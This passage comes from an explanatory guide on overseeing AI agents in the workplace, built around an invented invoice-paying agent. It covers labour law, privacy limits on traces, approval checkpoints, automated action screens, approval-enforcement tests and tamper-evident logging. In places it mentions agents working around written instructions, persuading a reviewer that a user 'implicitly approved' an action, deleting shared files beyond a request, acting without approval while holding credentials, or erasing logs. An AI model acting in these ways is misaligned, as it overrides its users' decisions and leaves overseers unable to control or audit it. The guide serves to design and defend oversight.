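A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas gives some idea of how often such reviews might change the outcome. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third had lost access to their account at least once through an algorithm's decision, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The respondents were describing their own cases to an organisation that campaigns for them, so the true share may be lower. But even if only a fifth of those who lost access were wrongly suspended, the process would need a quick appeal.

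*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the Platform Work Directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli say Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Germany had not published a draft, and DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported in May that the government did not intend to extend the rules beyond platform work. Platforms can still be penalised in countries that have not adopted a law. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands was not among the countries that had adopted one.

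The invented company is not a platform, so the directive gives its clerks none of these rights, even if an agent assigns their work much as a platform would. A growing number of companies are in this position. In a Commission survey, 42 per cent of small and mid-sized EU companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, meaning software that organises work or helps to decide on staffing. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of the companies using it did so to monitor performance or productivity.

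### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

Parliament cannot propose laws itself, so its resolution asks the Commission to propose one that would give all employees in the EU rights similar to those of platform workers. Employers would have to explain in writing what a system does, what data it collects and how people oversee it, no later than an affected employee's first working day and again before substantial changes. A person would always have to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline. Employees could ask for an explanation of any decision that an algorithm had substantially supported, and for a review if they believed the decision infringed their rights.

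The Commission included algorithmic management in its consultation on a Quality Jobs Act (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). A leaked draft would forbid algorithms from dismissing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). Stanciuc's *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (2026) reports that the drafts would also ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data, with possible exceptions for monitoring fatigue in high-risk settings. An employer worried about tired reviewers should therefore not plan to measure their attention with brain-monitoring headsets. The Commission scheduled the proposal for 15 December 2026 and may still change the text, which Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on.

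### American rules and official guidance

In the United States, duties of this kind come mainly from states and cities. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal to notify workers. New York City has required annual bias audits and advance notice for certain hiring and promotion tools since 2023. California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. From January 2027, the state's separate privacy rules will require many larger businesses to give notice before they use automated tools for significant decisions.

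In October 2024, the Department of Labor advised employers to give workers advance notice of AI, train them and keep meaningful human oversight of significant employment decisions. The advice was voluntary and rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Employers can still use its ideas, but they should not cite it as current federal policy.

Official bodies elsewhere recommend much the same transparency but differ more on what employees can do if they object. Acas, the UK's workplace advisory service, encourages employers to consult staff and set a clear policy on AI. Under the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. IMDA recommends giving users a human contact to alert but doesn't suggest a deadline for an answer. An employer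 who wants a practical standard could reasonably adopt the Platform Work Directive's two-week deadline.

### When the agent's trace also records the staff

Overseeing an agent depends on its trace, the ordered record of one run's instructions, retrieved sources, tool calls, results, approvals and outputs. A trace of the run that handled the cleaning firm's invoice also shows which clerk approved the payment, when she received the request and when she approved it. It may include an email thread that the agent retrieved to understand the invoice, in which a colleague mentions his surgery.

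The company has a good reason to record how long the clerk takes to approve each payment. IMDA recommends monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent, to detect automation bias. If she spends four seconds on each payment, the timestamps may be the only sign that nobody is really checking. But the timestamps also measure her pace more closely than most supervisors could. If she approves 1,000 payments a day, the traces will contain 125,000 of her timed decisions after six months (about 125 working days).

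Using those times to rank clerks would also damage the oversight they were meant to protect, because a clerk who knows that slow reviews count against her will approve faster. If an AI system does the ranking, that use is probably high-risk as well.

The GDPR requires the company to specify why it collects personal data and not to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. The company could collect the traces to find the cause of wrong payments, check whether review works, and investigate suspected fraud. It would not use them to set pay or for routine appraisal. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, similarly recommended in its 1997 code of practice on workers' data that employers not control workers' behaviour with data collected to keep computer systems secure and working properly. The company can't avoid these limits by having clerks sign a consent form,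 because consent is rarely free when an employer asks for it, as Parliament's resolution points out.

Suppose the traces show that one clerk never opens the contracts. Talking to her or giving her fewer payments to review serves the purpose of checking whether review works, but disciplining her on the timestamps alone does not. She may have a good explanation, such as reading the contracts on a second screen outside the agent's view. The company should decide how it will handle such a case before it starts recording.

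Access rules and retention periods then make the purpose limit something more than a promise. The settings below are assumptions for the invented company.

| Part of the trace | Purpose | Who sees it with names | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection of a payment | Evidence for the accounts | Accounts managers, auditors | As long as tax law requires for the invoice |
| Time taken over each approval | Detecting rushed reviews | One analyst; managers see weekly group figures | Names removed after 30 days |
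| Employees' messages to the agent | Establishing what it was asked to do | An investigator who records a reason | Six months |
| Emails and files the agent retrieved | Finding the source of a mistake | An investigator who records a reason | No copy, only a link to the stored version |

The link keeps details of the colleague's surgery out of a second archive. The link works only if the email or file system preserves old versions, because otherwise an investigator could not see what the agent read at the time.

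IMDA also advises companies to make records of an agent's failures impossible to delete, but the GDPR lets a company keep data that identify people only for as long as it needs them. The company can often satisfy both by keeping the record of the failed run and removing the names. This does not work in a very small team, because if only one clerk approves payments, everybody knows that the "group figures" are hers. The company would then have to delete the timings of her approvals or report them over periods long enough to reveal little about any one day.

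If the system is high-risk, the AI Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the company cannot protect employees' privacy by deleting them every week. In California, the four-year rule may apply as well. Neither rule requires the company to let every manager read the logs, so while it keeps them, it has to protect employees mainly by restricting access.

Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. The invented company could adopt every setting in the table and still expect its clerk to clear 240 payments an hour, which leaves her 15 seconds for each. Workers' representatives are better placed than a data protection officer to object to such a target, if the company consults them before the agent goes live. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting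 workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. Three firms are too few to show that the result would be the same elsewhere, but the experiment is some evidence against the common worry that consultation cancels out the productivity gains.

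## Deciding which actions need approval and making the approval count

An approval checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the agent must wait for a person's decision. For checkpoints to prevent mistakes, a company has to sort the agent's actions, decide how many of them people should review, write requests that a reviewer can judge, remove unnecessary requests, and check that each decision controls what happens next. The order matters because even very clear requests do little good if a reviewer gets 600 of them a day.

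### Sorting the agent's actions

The company first lists everything the agent could do with its tools, including actions nobody expects. For each action, it asks how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and what an unusual case would look like. It then decides whether the agent may take the action freely ("allowed"), must ask for approval first ("ask"), or may not take it ("forbidden").

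IMDA suggests checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything beyond a limit that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

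For the invented company's invoice agent, the sorted list might look like this. The settings are assumptions.

| Action | What a mistake could do | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, contract or supplier record | Very little | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Draft a payment | Leave a wrong entry among the drafts | Yes | Allowed |
| Put a payment on hold | Delay a supplier's money | Yes | Allowed |
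| Release a routine payment | Overpay by a modest sum | Only if the supplier cooperates | Allowed |
| Release a payment with a warning sign (no readable contract, new bank account, unusual amount) | Overpay by a lot, or pay a fraudster | Only if the recipient cooperates | Ask |
| Email a supplier | Reveal or promise something | No | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Send every later payment to a fraudster | Rarely | Forbidden |
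| Delete a financial record | Destroy evidence | No | Forbidden |

The agent may put a payment on hold without approval, because this is the safest action it can take and waiting for approval would delay it. It is not allowed to change a supplier's bank details even with approval, because a fraudster needs a tired clerk to approve only one such request. A person makes that change after phoning the supplier.

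Warning signs need to be chosen carefully. A rule that flags unusual amounts would miss the cleaning firm's €12,000 invoice, because last month's invoice contained the same overcharge. The rule about unreadable contracts would stop it.

The Chinese technology company Tencent has sorted actions this way for CodeBuddy, a coding agent its own engineers use. According to IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs it to edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or make network requests. Approval to edit a file lasts only for that session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for the project or command. External tools have their own allow, ask and deny rules. Users can relax the defaults for a prototype that holds no live passwords, and should tighten them for projects that touch sensitive data or live systems.

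The permanent approvals look like the weak spot, because the agent can later add instructions to an approved command that the user never saw. Tencent therefore monitors commands for suspicious changes. If a pre-approved command for fetching documentation includes an extra instruction that writes a file, CodeBuddy can prompt the user again. The case study doesn't report how often this works.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its own IT support tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Other companies would do well to consider whether a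 person can realistically review each step, because requiring approval from someone who has no time to review an action delays it without adding any real oversight.

The World Economic Forum offers a form for recording the result, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It covers one agent system in one workflow, so the company would need another profile if it also used the invoice agent to chase customers' debts. The profile has seven sections, from the agent's identity and scope to sign-offs and review dates. The section on authority divides actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, which correspond to allowed, ask and forbidden. It also contains a register of "consequential events", meaning actions with significant legal, financial or other effects. For a payment without a readable contract, the entry might read:

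- **Why it matters:** money leaves the company at an unchecked price.
- **Reversible:** only if the supplier cooperates.
- **Checkpoint:** before the payment goes to the bank.
- **Approver:** the clerk on duty.
- **Escalation:** the head of accounts, after two hours.

The section is complete only when every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver. This test reveals actions that everyone assumed someone else was approving. The Forum presents the profile as an early contribution to a future standard and gives no results from companies that have used it.

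Companies should enforce a "forbidden" entry in an agent's profile by blocking the tool through access rights. IMDA advises this because an agent may forget or get around a written instruction. The Forum adds that an agent can't delegate authority it doesn't have, so the company should make sure the invoice agent can't change bank details by asking another agent to do it.

### Choosing how much to review

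IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so a literal reading of its list would require human approval for all 1,000 daily payments. Suppose 20 of them are wrong and a proper review takes three minutes, or 30 seconds for each of the six actions behind an invoice. The table compares some ways to review the payments. All figures are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

| What people review | Share of errors in the reviewed pile | Share of those that reviewers catch | Hours a day | Errors left |
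|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with tired reviewers | 100% | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| All 1,000, with alert reviewers | 100% | 80% | 50 | 4 |
| The riskiest 100 | 70% | 80% | 5 | About 9 |
| A random 100 | 10% | 80% | 5 | About 18 |

Reviewing the riskiest 100 invoices catches about 11 errors (20 × 0.7 × 0.8). Reviewing every invoice catches more only if reviewers spot over 56 per cent of errors (0.7 × 0.8). A fresh reviewer probably would, but one on her 150th invoice might not.

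The saving depends almost entirely on the ranking, as the comparison with a random 100 shows. The company should therefore check whether the riskiest 100 invoices contain 70 per cent of the errors, which it can do by reviewing a random sample of the other 900 over several weeks. If the assumption is right, those 900 contain about six errors a day.

Full review can still be the better choice. With alert reviewers, it leaves 4 errors, compared with 9 under selective review, and takes 45 more hours, or a little over nine hours for each extra error caught. If an error costs the company €500 on average, full review is cheaper than selective review as long as a clerk's time costs less than about €53 an hour. But it needs more than six full-time clerks, who must stay alert while 98 per cent of what they see is correct.

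A company can also choose its level of review from test results. *READY or Not*, by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, proposes a way to do this. The company sets a reliability target, which is the share of cases that must be correct after both the agent and the reviewers have finished. It then runs the agent on cases with known answers. It uses half the cases to select the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target, then tests that policy unchanged on the other half. To reduce the chance of a policy passing by luck, the method accepts it only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

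For a policy that accepts some finished cases and sends the rest to a person, reliability is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those accepted cases that are right, and h is the share of the other cases that are right after review.

The test used 16 AI systems and 750 medical-audit cases. In a typical case, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a clinician, with a target of 76 per cent.

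GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the formula, about 84 per cent of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

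Two of the 16 systems could not use such a policy. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2 per cent with only 10.9 per cent of cases reviewed, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings took only five values, which left no workable threshold, so it qualified only when a clinician reviewed every case. The other 14 systems qualified with 21 to 68 per cent of cases reviewed.

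The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, regardless of how many cases they reviewed or how hard the cases were. They report that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewer accuracy fell to about 68 per cent, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81 per cent. Deployers should measure their own reviewers' accuracy, particularly because the policy sends reviewers the harder cases. Even if reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, none of these policies could reach 95 per cent.

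For the invoice agent, a target of 99 per cent would allow ten wrong payments a day. Having tired clerks review every invoice and reviewing only the riskiest 100 would both meet the target, and the READY method would select the riskiest 100 because that takes a tenth of the time. Proving that the target is met would be harder, because nine errors is so close to the limit of ten. The company would need to know the correct answers for roughly 16,000 invoices before the confidence bound rose above 99 per cent, but only about 600 for a target of 98.5 per cent.

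### Writing the request

A request should tell the reviewer what the agent wants to do, what will happen if it does, what evidence it has and what could be wrong. IMDA recommends keeping requests short and leaving out long logs and raw data. For the cleaning firm's invoice, the clerk could see:

| Part | Text on the clerk's screen |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €12,000 to the cleaning firm, to the account on its supplier record |
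| Effect | The money leaves at 16:00 today; after that, only the supplier can return it |
| Evidence | Contract scan unreadable; price compared with last month's invoice (links to both) |
| Risk | Nobody has checked this price against the contract |
| Choices | Approve, change the amount, or reject and send back with a reason |

The agent in the earlier example would instead have written "Pay €12,000? Contract check passed". The payment software should therefore fill in the action and evidence from its own records of which files the agent opened and what it tried to do. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

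Anthropic took a similar precaution when it built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's commentary. Otherwise the agent might persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier".

A model's explanation can still help when the action is hard to read. When CodeBuddy proposes a long command to back up a database, it explains in plain language that it will compress the copy and leave the original unchanged, and where it will save the copy. Few people could work that out from the command. The screen should label this text as the agent's explanation so that the reviewer doesn't mistake it for a record.

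The options a reviewer is given also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, describes allow-or-deny as the minimal version and notes that some products, including the coding agent Devin, also let people attach comments or changes. With only two buttons, a clerk who knows that the price should be €11,500 has to reject the whole payment or approve the wrong amount. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers also give a written reason. The company should probably require this for only a few cases a day, since a clerk who has to write 100 reasons will soon start pasting the same one.

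A request can also cover several related actions. The survey describes a system that bundles them into a single decision while keeping each one visible. For example, the clerk could approve twelve invoices under one contract at once, as long as the request lists all twelve amounts.

The person can instead approve the agent's plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action. This doesn't prove that people review plans better, because they may just have more opinions about them. But a plan does reveal errors of method. A reviewer can easily question a rule such as "If the contract is unreadable, compare with last month's invoice" when it appears in a plan, but could easily miss it when approving the 40th payment that follows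 it.

Zafin, which makes software for banks, puts checkpoints at three stages: when a task comes in, when the agent has a plan, and when it has a result. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026), who all work for Zafin, describe in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* how reviewers can send work back to the agent at each stage. Their main results are estimates of effort saved, so it remains unclear which checkpoint catches the most errors.

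### Removing requests nobody needs

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, which would partly explain the high rate, but Anthropic also thinks that many people approve by reflex. In 25 per cent of interactive sessions, the prompts are switched off from the start. About half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are so broad that they permit almost anything. Too many approval requests can therefore leave a company with fewer real checkpoints than it planned.

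The simplest remedy is to narrow what the agent can do, so that fewer actions need approval. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, does this with the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of personnel issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those limits. One careful decision a month replaces many small ones, although a wrong salary can still go through if the total stays under the cap. The invoice agent could similarly have a daily payment limit and a list of approved accounts.

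Isolating an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work without affecting other systems, also reduces the number of approval requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The invoice agent, for example, could try out entries in a test copy of the payment system without moving money. But Anthropic's documentation warns that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. The real payment must also be made outside the test copy, so the approval checkpoint belongs just before it.

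Automated screening handles much of what remains. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without review. Other actions go to a second model that looks for anything destructive or beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to "clean up". If the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to involve a person.

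In Anthropic's early tests, the screen wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic later compared auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it, while the automated screen blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

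The comparison is weakened because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic sells the product that won. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start. If the invented company's clerks caught only 13.6 per cent of errors when reviewing everything, they would find about three of the 20 wrong payments in 50 hours of work, so the assumption that tired reviewers catch half may be too high.

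Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses a similar screen for actions that its standing permissions and sandbox don't already cover. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the screen blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews. Blocks go back to the agent first, and only about 7 per cent of chats lead to any interruption for the user. Some enterprise customers previously had roughly 40 per cent of actions blocked, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 7 per cent, which is a share of chats across all customers. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the screen allows actions it should block, so their figures show that it rarely interrupts users but not how safe it is.

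These results don't carry over directly to invoices, because the coding screens flag commands that are dangerous or unauthorised. A €500 overpayment is neither, since the company did ask the agent to pay the cleaning firm. An invoice screen would need to check prices, accounts and contracts. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't have to make them less attentive. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a Digital Watch news article summarising an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. A company's regular oversight reviews are the place to decide whether to loosen its checkpoints as its own staff gain experience.

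### Checking that the decision takes effect

A clerk can make the right decision about a payment without affecting whether it goes through. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approvals and rejections control what agents do. They gave three language models 100 customer-service cases each in a simulated shop. They ran every case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and checked the shop's records for changes.

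None of the 300 rejections led to the rejected action. Of the 300 approvals, seven were left unfinished. In one case, the agent carried out one approved action and then asked again about another that the person had already approved. In another, it reported a price difference and asked for confirmation, which a customer might well want, so not all seven are clear faults.

The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but did not always restart the approved step after a pause, and 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approvals when both arrived in the same reply, but handled separate replies correctly. In tests with a third framework, Agno, the reviewer approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve,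 and the transfer still went through.

The researchers also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links software into automated sequences. Four of 59 comparable workflows carried out the protected action after a rejection. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social-media post, all without checking the reviewer's decision. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved". An auditor who only confirmed that each workflow had an approval step would have passed all four.

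The tests found these faults in widely available software, and a demonstration with one approval and one rejection might miss several of them. The researchers picked cases and workflows that suited their tests, so these rates don't measure how common such faults are in companies.

Two tests follow from the audit: approved work must happen, and rejected work must not. A company needs both, because an agent that never acts passes the rejection test, and an agent that ignores its reviewers passes the approval test. For the invoice agent, testers can put two identical invoices into a test copy of the payment system, approve one and reject the other. They should then look at the list of payments sent to the bank, since the agent's own report or a green tick proves nothing. They should repeat the test under awkward conditions:

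- Two approvals arrive at the same moment.
- The system restarts between the request and the decision.
- The clerk withdraws an approval before the payment leaves.
- The amount or bank account changes after she has approved.

The researchers calculate that even after 100 correct rejections in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent.

The change of bank account is the most dangerous of these conditions. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes that each approval should work only once and lapse if the target, the value or the state of the task changes. An approval to pay €12,000 into the cleaning firm's usual account would then not allow a payment into any other account.

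A system has to enforce the approval requirement. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that the person who approved a software change used to hold the login needed to make it, so the same person controlled both steps. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change separately, so the agent can go ahead without that person's approval. The paper proposes keeping the login away from the agent, in a separate component that acts only after finding a valid decision on record. At the invented company, the payment system would hold the bank login and refuse any payment without a matching approval or a rule that allows it.

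The same component can handle cases where no reviewer responds. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable or if no approval rule covers the action. Claude Code ends the run when it reaches its limit on blocked actions and nobody is available to ask. Zafin's system pauses a task until a person answers the agent's question.

Parking suits invoices better, because it delays the payment without cancelling it. But if the clerk is ill for a week, the payment may be late and the supplier may charge for it. The company should set a time, well before the payment is due, after which an unanswered request goes to a named deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the payment stays on hold.

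## Recording what an agent did so that a person can follow it

A supplier may dispute a payment months after an agent prepared it and a clerk approved it. By then the clerk will probably have forgotten the payment and the agent may be running on a different model, so the company has to rely on its records, whether or not the AI Act's logging duties apply to the agent.

### Listing the agents

A record that names "agent 7" is of little use if nobody knows who runs agent 7. IMDA therefore recommends that one central system issue every agent's identity and track its permissions, which also lets the company remove identities it no longer needs. Each agent should have its own identity, which it can prove with a cryptographic key and which belongs to a particular user, department or supervising agent. For the invented company's invoice agent, the entry might read:

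- identity: ap-agent-01, with its own login
- owner: the head of accounts
- acts for: the accounts department, or a named employee who asks it a question
- permissions: read invoices, contracts and supplier records; draft and hold payments; release routine payments
- version: agent 3.2, instructions 14, and the exact name of the model

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a company can identify the agent at fault and still not find the person responsible. The agent may share a login with others, it may serve several people without recording who gave it which task, or the company may never have linked the agent's identity to an owner. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, for example, the payment system would record all its work as hers. The researchers also want a separate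 identity for each running copy of an agent. If the company runs ten copies at the end of the month and one receives a damaged supplier file, an investigator needs to know which payments that copy prepared.

According to IMDA, existing access systems work poorly for agents that serve several people with different permissions or that start other agents. As a rule of thumb, it recommends that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and that the company should record each time a user gives an agent access.

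### What goes into a trace

The trace should let someone who wasn't there work out what the agent did, what it based its actions on, and what changed as a result. To do this, it needs to include eight kinds of information.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When each step began and ended | Nobody can tell whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent and model version | Identity from the inventory; versions of the software, instructions and model | A fault that started with an update looks random |
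| Instruction | The task as given, and who gave it | A bad order looks the same as a misread one |
| Sources | Each document opened, its version, and a link | An investigator reads a contract that someone has since replaced |
| Tool calls | The tool and its exact inputs (its "arguments") | A search for the wrong supplier looks like a search for the right one |
| Results | What the tool returned, including errors | "No contract" and "unreadable contract" look alike |
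| Approvals | Who decided what, when, and what the request showed | Nobody can tell whether the clerk saw the warning |
| Final effect | The change in the outside system, as that system recorded it | The agent's own "paid" is the only evidence |

Here is a short trace for the cleaning firm's invoice, with invented details. The run took place on 17 November 2026. The trace would begin with the agent's identity and versions, copied from the inventory, and the standing instruction from the head of accounts to "pay valid invoices on time".

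| Time | Step and inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read invoice 2291 | €12,000; account ending 4471 |
| 09:14:05 | Look up supplier 118, record of 3 September | Name and account match |
| 09:14:09 | Open contract 77, scan of 12 January 2024 | Error: no readable text |
| 09:14:12 | Open invoice 2207 (October) and compare price | €12,000; same price |
| 09:14:15 | Apply payment policy, version 8 | No readable contract: ask |
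| 09:14:16 | Propose payment of €12,000; send request to clerk on duty | Payment on hold |
| 10:31:40 | Clerk 3 opens contract 77 | Scan displayed |
| 10:34:05 | Clerk 3 changes amount to €11,500 and approves | Reason: "contract price" |
| 16:00:03 | Payment system sends €11,500 to account ending 4471 | Bank confirms receipt |

The third and fourth lines show that the agent used an old invoice instead of the contract. A trace that recorded only successful steps would have omitted the third line and made the fourth look like a sensible extra check. The last line comes from the payment system, not from the agent.

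### What a tracing standard adds

Without a common standard, a company with agents from several vendors would have to search several kinds of log, each with its own names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, offers shared names. It represents each operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and a span can contain other spans. A whole invoice run could be one span, containing a smaller span for each call to the model or a tool. An engineer can then see which step took 40 seconds or returned an error. IMDA suggests using standards like this to connect agents to existing monitoring systems.

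OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's identity and version, the data source it used, the model it requested, and the model that produced the response. The two model names can differ, for example when the request uses a general name and the response comes from a particular dated version.

Switching on OpenTelemetry does not produce the trace above. The agent's standing instructions and the messages to and from the model are optional fields, because they may contain personal data. With those fields off, a company might know how much text the model produced but not what it wrote. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents also list no field for a person's approval or for the version of a source document. TinyFish, an AI company, similarly argues that the fields help a developer by identifying the software that ran, but that an auditor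 also wants to know who authorised it and within what limits. The company has to add the missing fields itself.

The names may also change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Tools built for older versions are supposed to keep using the old names unless someone switches on the new ones, so two agents that both "support OpenTelemetry" may label the same thing differently. A buyer should ask vendors which version they use and request a sample trace.

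### Keeping the record intact

The clerk who approved a bad payment and the vendor whose agent prepared it both have a reason to want the record gone. An agent assigned to free up storage could also delete it if it has access to the log files. The company should therefore let agents add log entries but not change or remove them, and give control of the log store to someone who runs neither the agent nor the accounts department.

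The log can also make tampering visible. Software calculates a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and includes it in the next entry. If someone edits or removes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly save the latest one somewhere else.

Removing an employee's name later would also break the chain, so the sample trace calls the approver "clerk 3". The company keeps the clerk's name in a separate table and can erase it there without changing the trace.

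Protecting log entries from deletion does not help if the agent never wrote them. A daily count can reveal missing entries. If 1,000 invoices came in and the log store holds 996 runs, four are missing. If the bank made a payment that matches no run, a supplier was paid outside the recorded process.

### Why a complete log is not enough

The 7,230-word log about presidents' birthplaces came from a run by Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, analysed. One agent plans and directs the work, and the others write code, run it, read files and browse the web. The question was which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, and the agents got it wrong. (The answer is Braintree and Honolulu.)

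At 240 words a minute, that log takes half an hour to read, though a person could answer the question with a list of birthplaces and a map. The researchers chose this question because the team consistently failed it, and failed runs may be longer than successful ones. But even if the invoice agent produced only a tenth as much text per invoice, reading all the logs would take 50 hours a day. The researchers also interviewed five developers at Microsoft who build such systems. The developers usually saved all the messages in one text file, read it after the run, and had trouble working out where things had gone wrong.

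In the fruit-fly case that Passi and Singh observed, it was hard to know what to look for. The output file was tidy, and nothing in it showed that the agent had used a single fly to represent the group. If the summary had included the line "flies included in average: 1", anyone in the lab would probably have noticed the problem.

### Showing what matters first

Actionable transparency means showing an overseer the few signs that reveal a failure in time to correct it, instead of everything the agent did. Passi and Singh complain that many designers start from what the system can easily display, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, when they should start from what the user needs to notice.

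In another task at the same lab, an agent had to determine when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. To check the result, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, he can see in seconds that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

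The plot doesn't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the lines would still alternate. A company therefore has to choose its signs based on the failures it worries about, and add new ones as it discovers more. For invoices, an obvious sign is the document from which the agent took the price it used for comparison.

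A usable record can have three layers. The first is a summary that fits on one screen. For the cleaning firm, it might read: "The invoice was for €12,000. The agent could not read the contract and used last month's invoice. A clerk found the contract price and changed the payment to €11,500. The payment was made at 16:00." The second layer holds the deciding evidence, here the contract page with the price, the invoice, and the clerk's decision. The third is the full trace. Each statement in the summary should link to its evidence, and each piece of evidence to its line in the trace. Passi and Singh similarly recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it.

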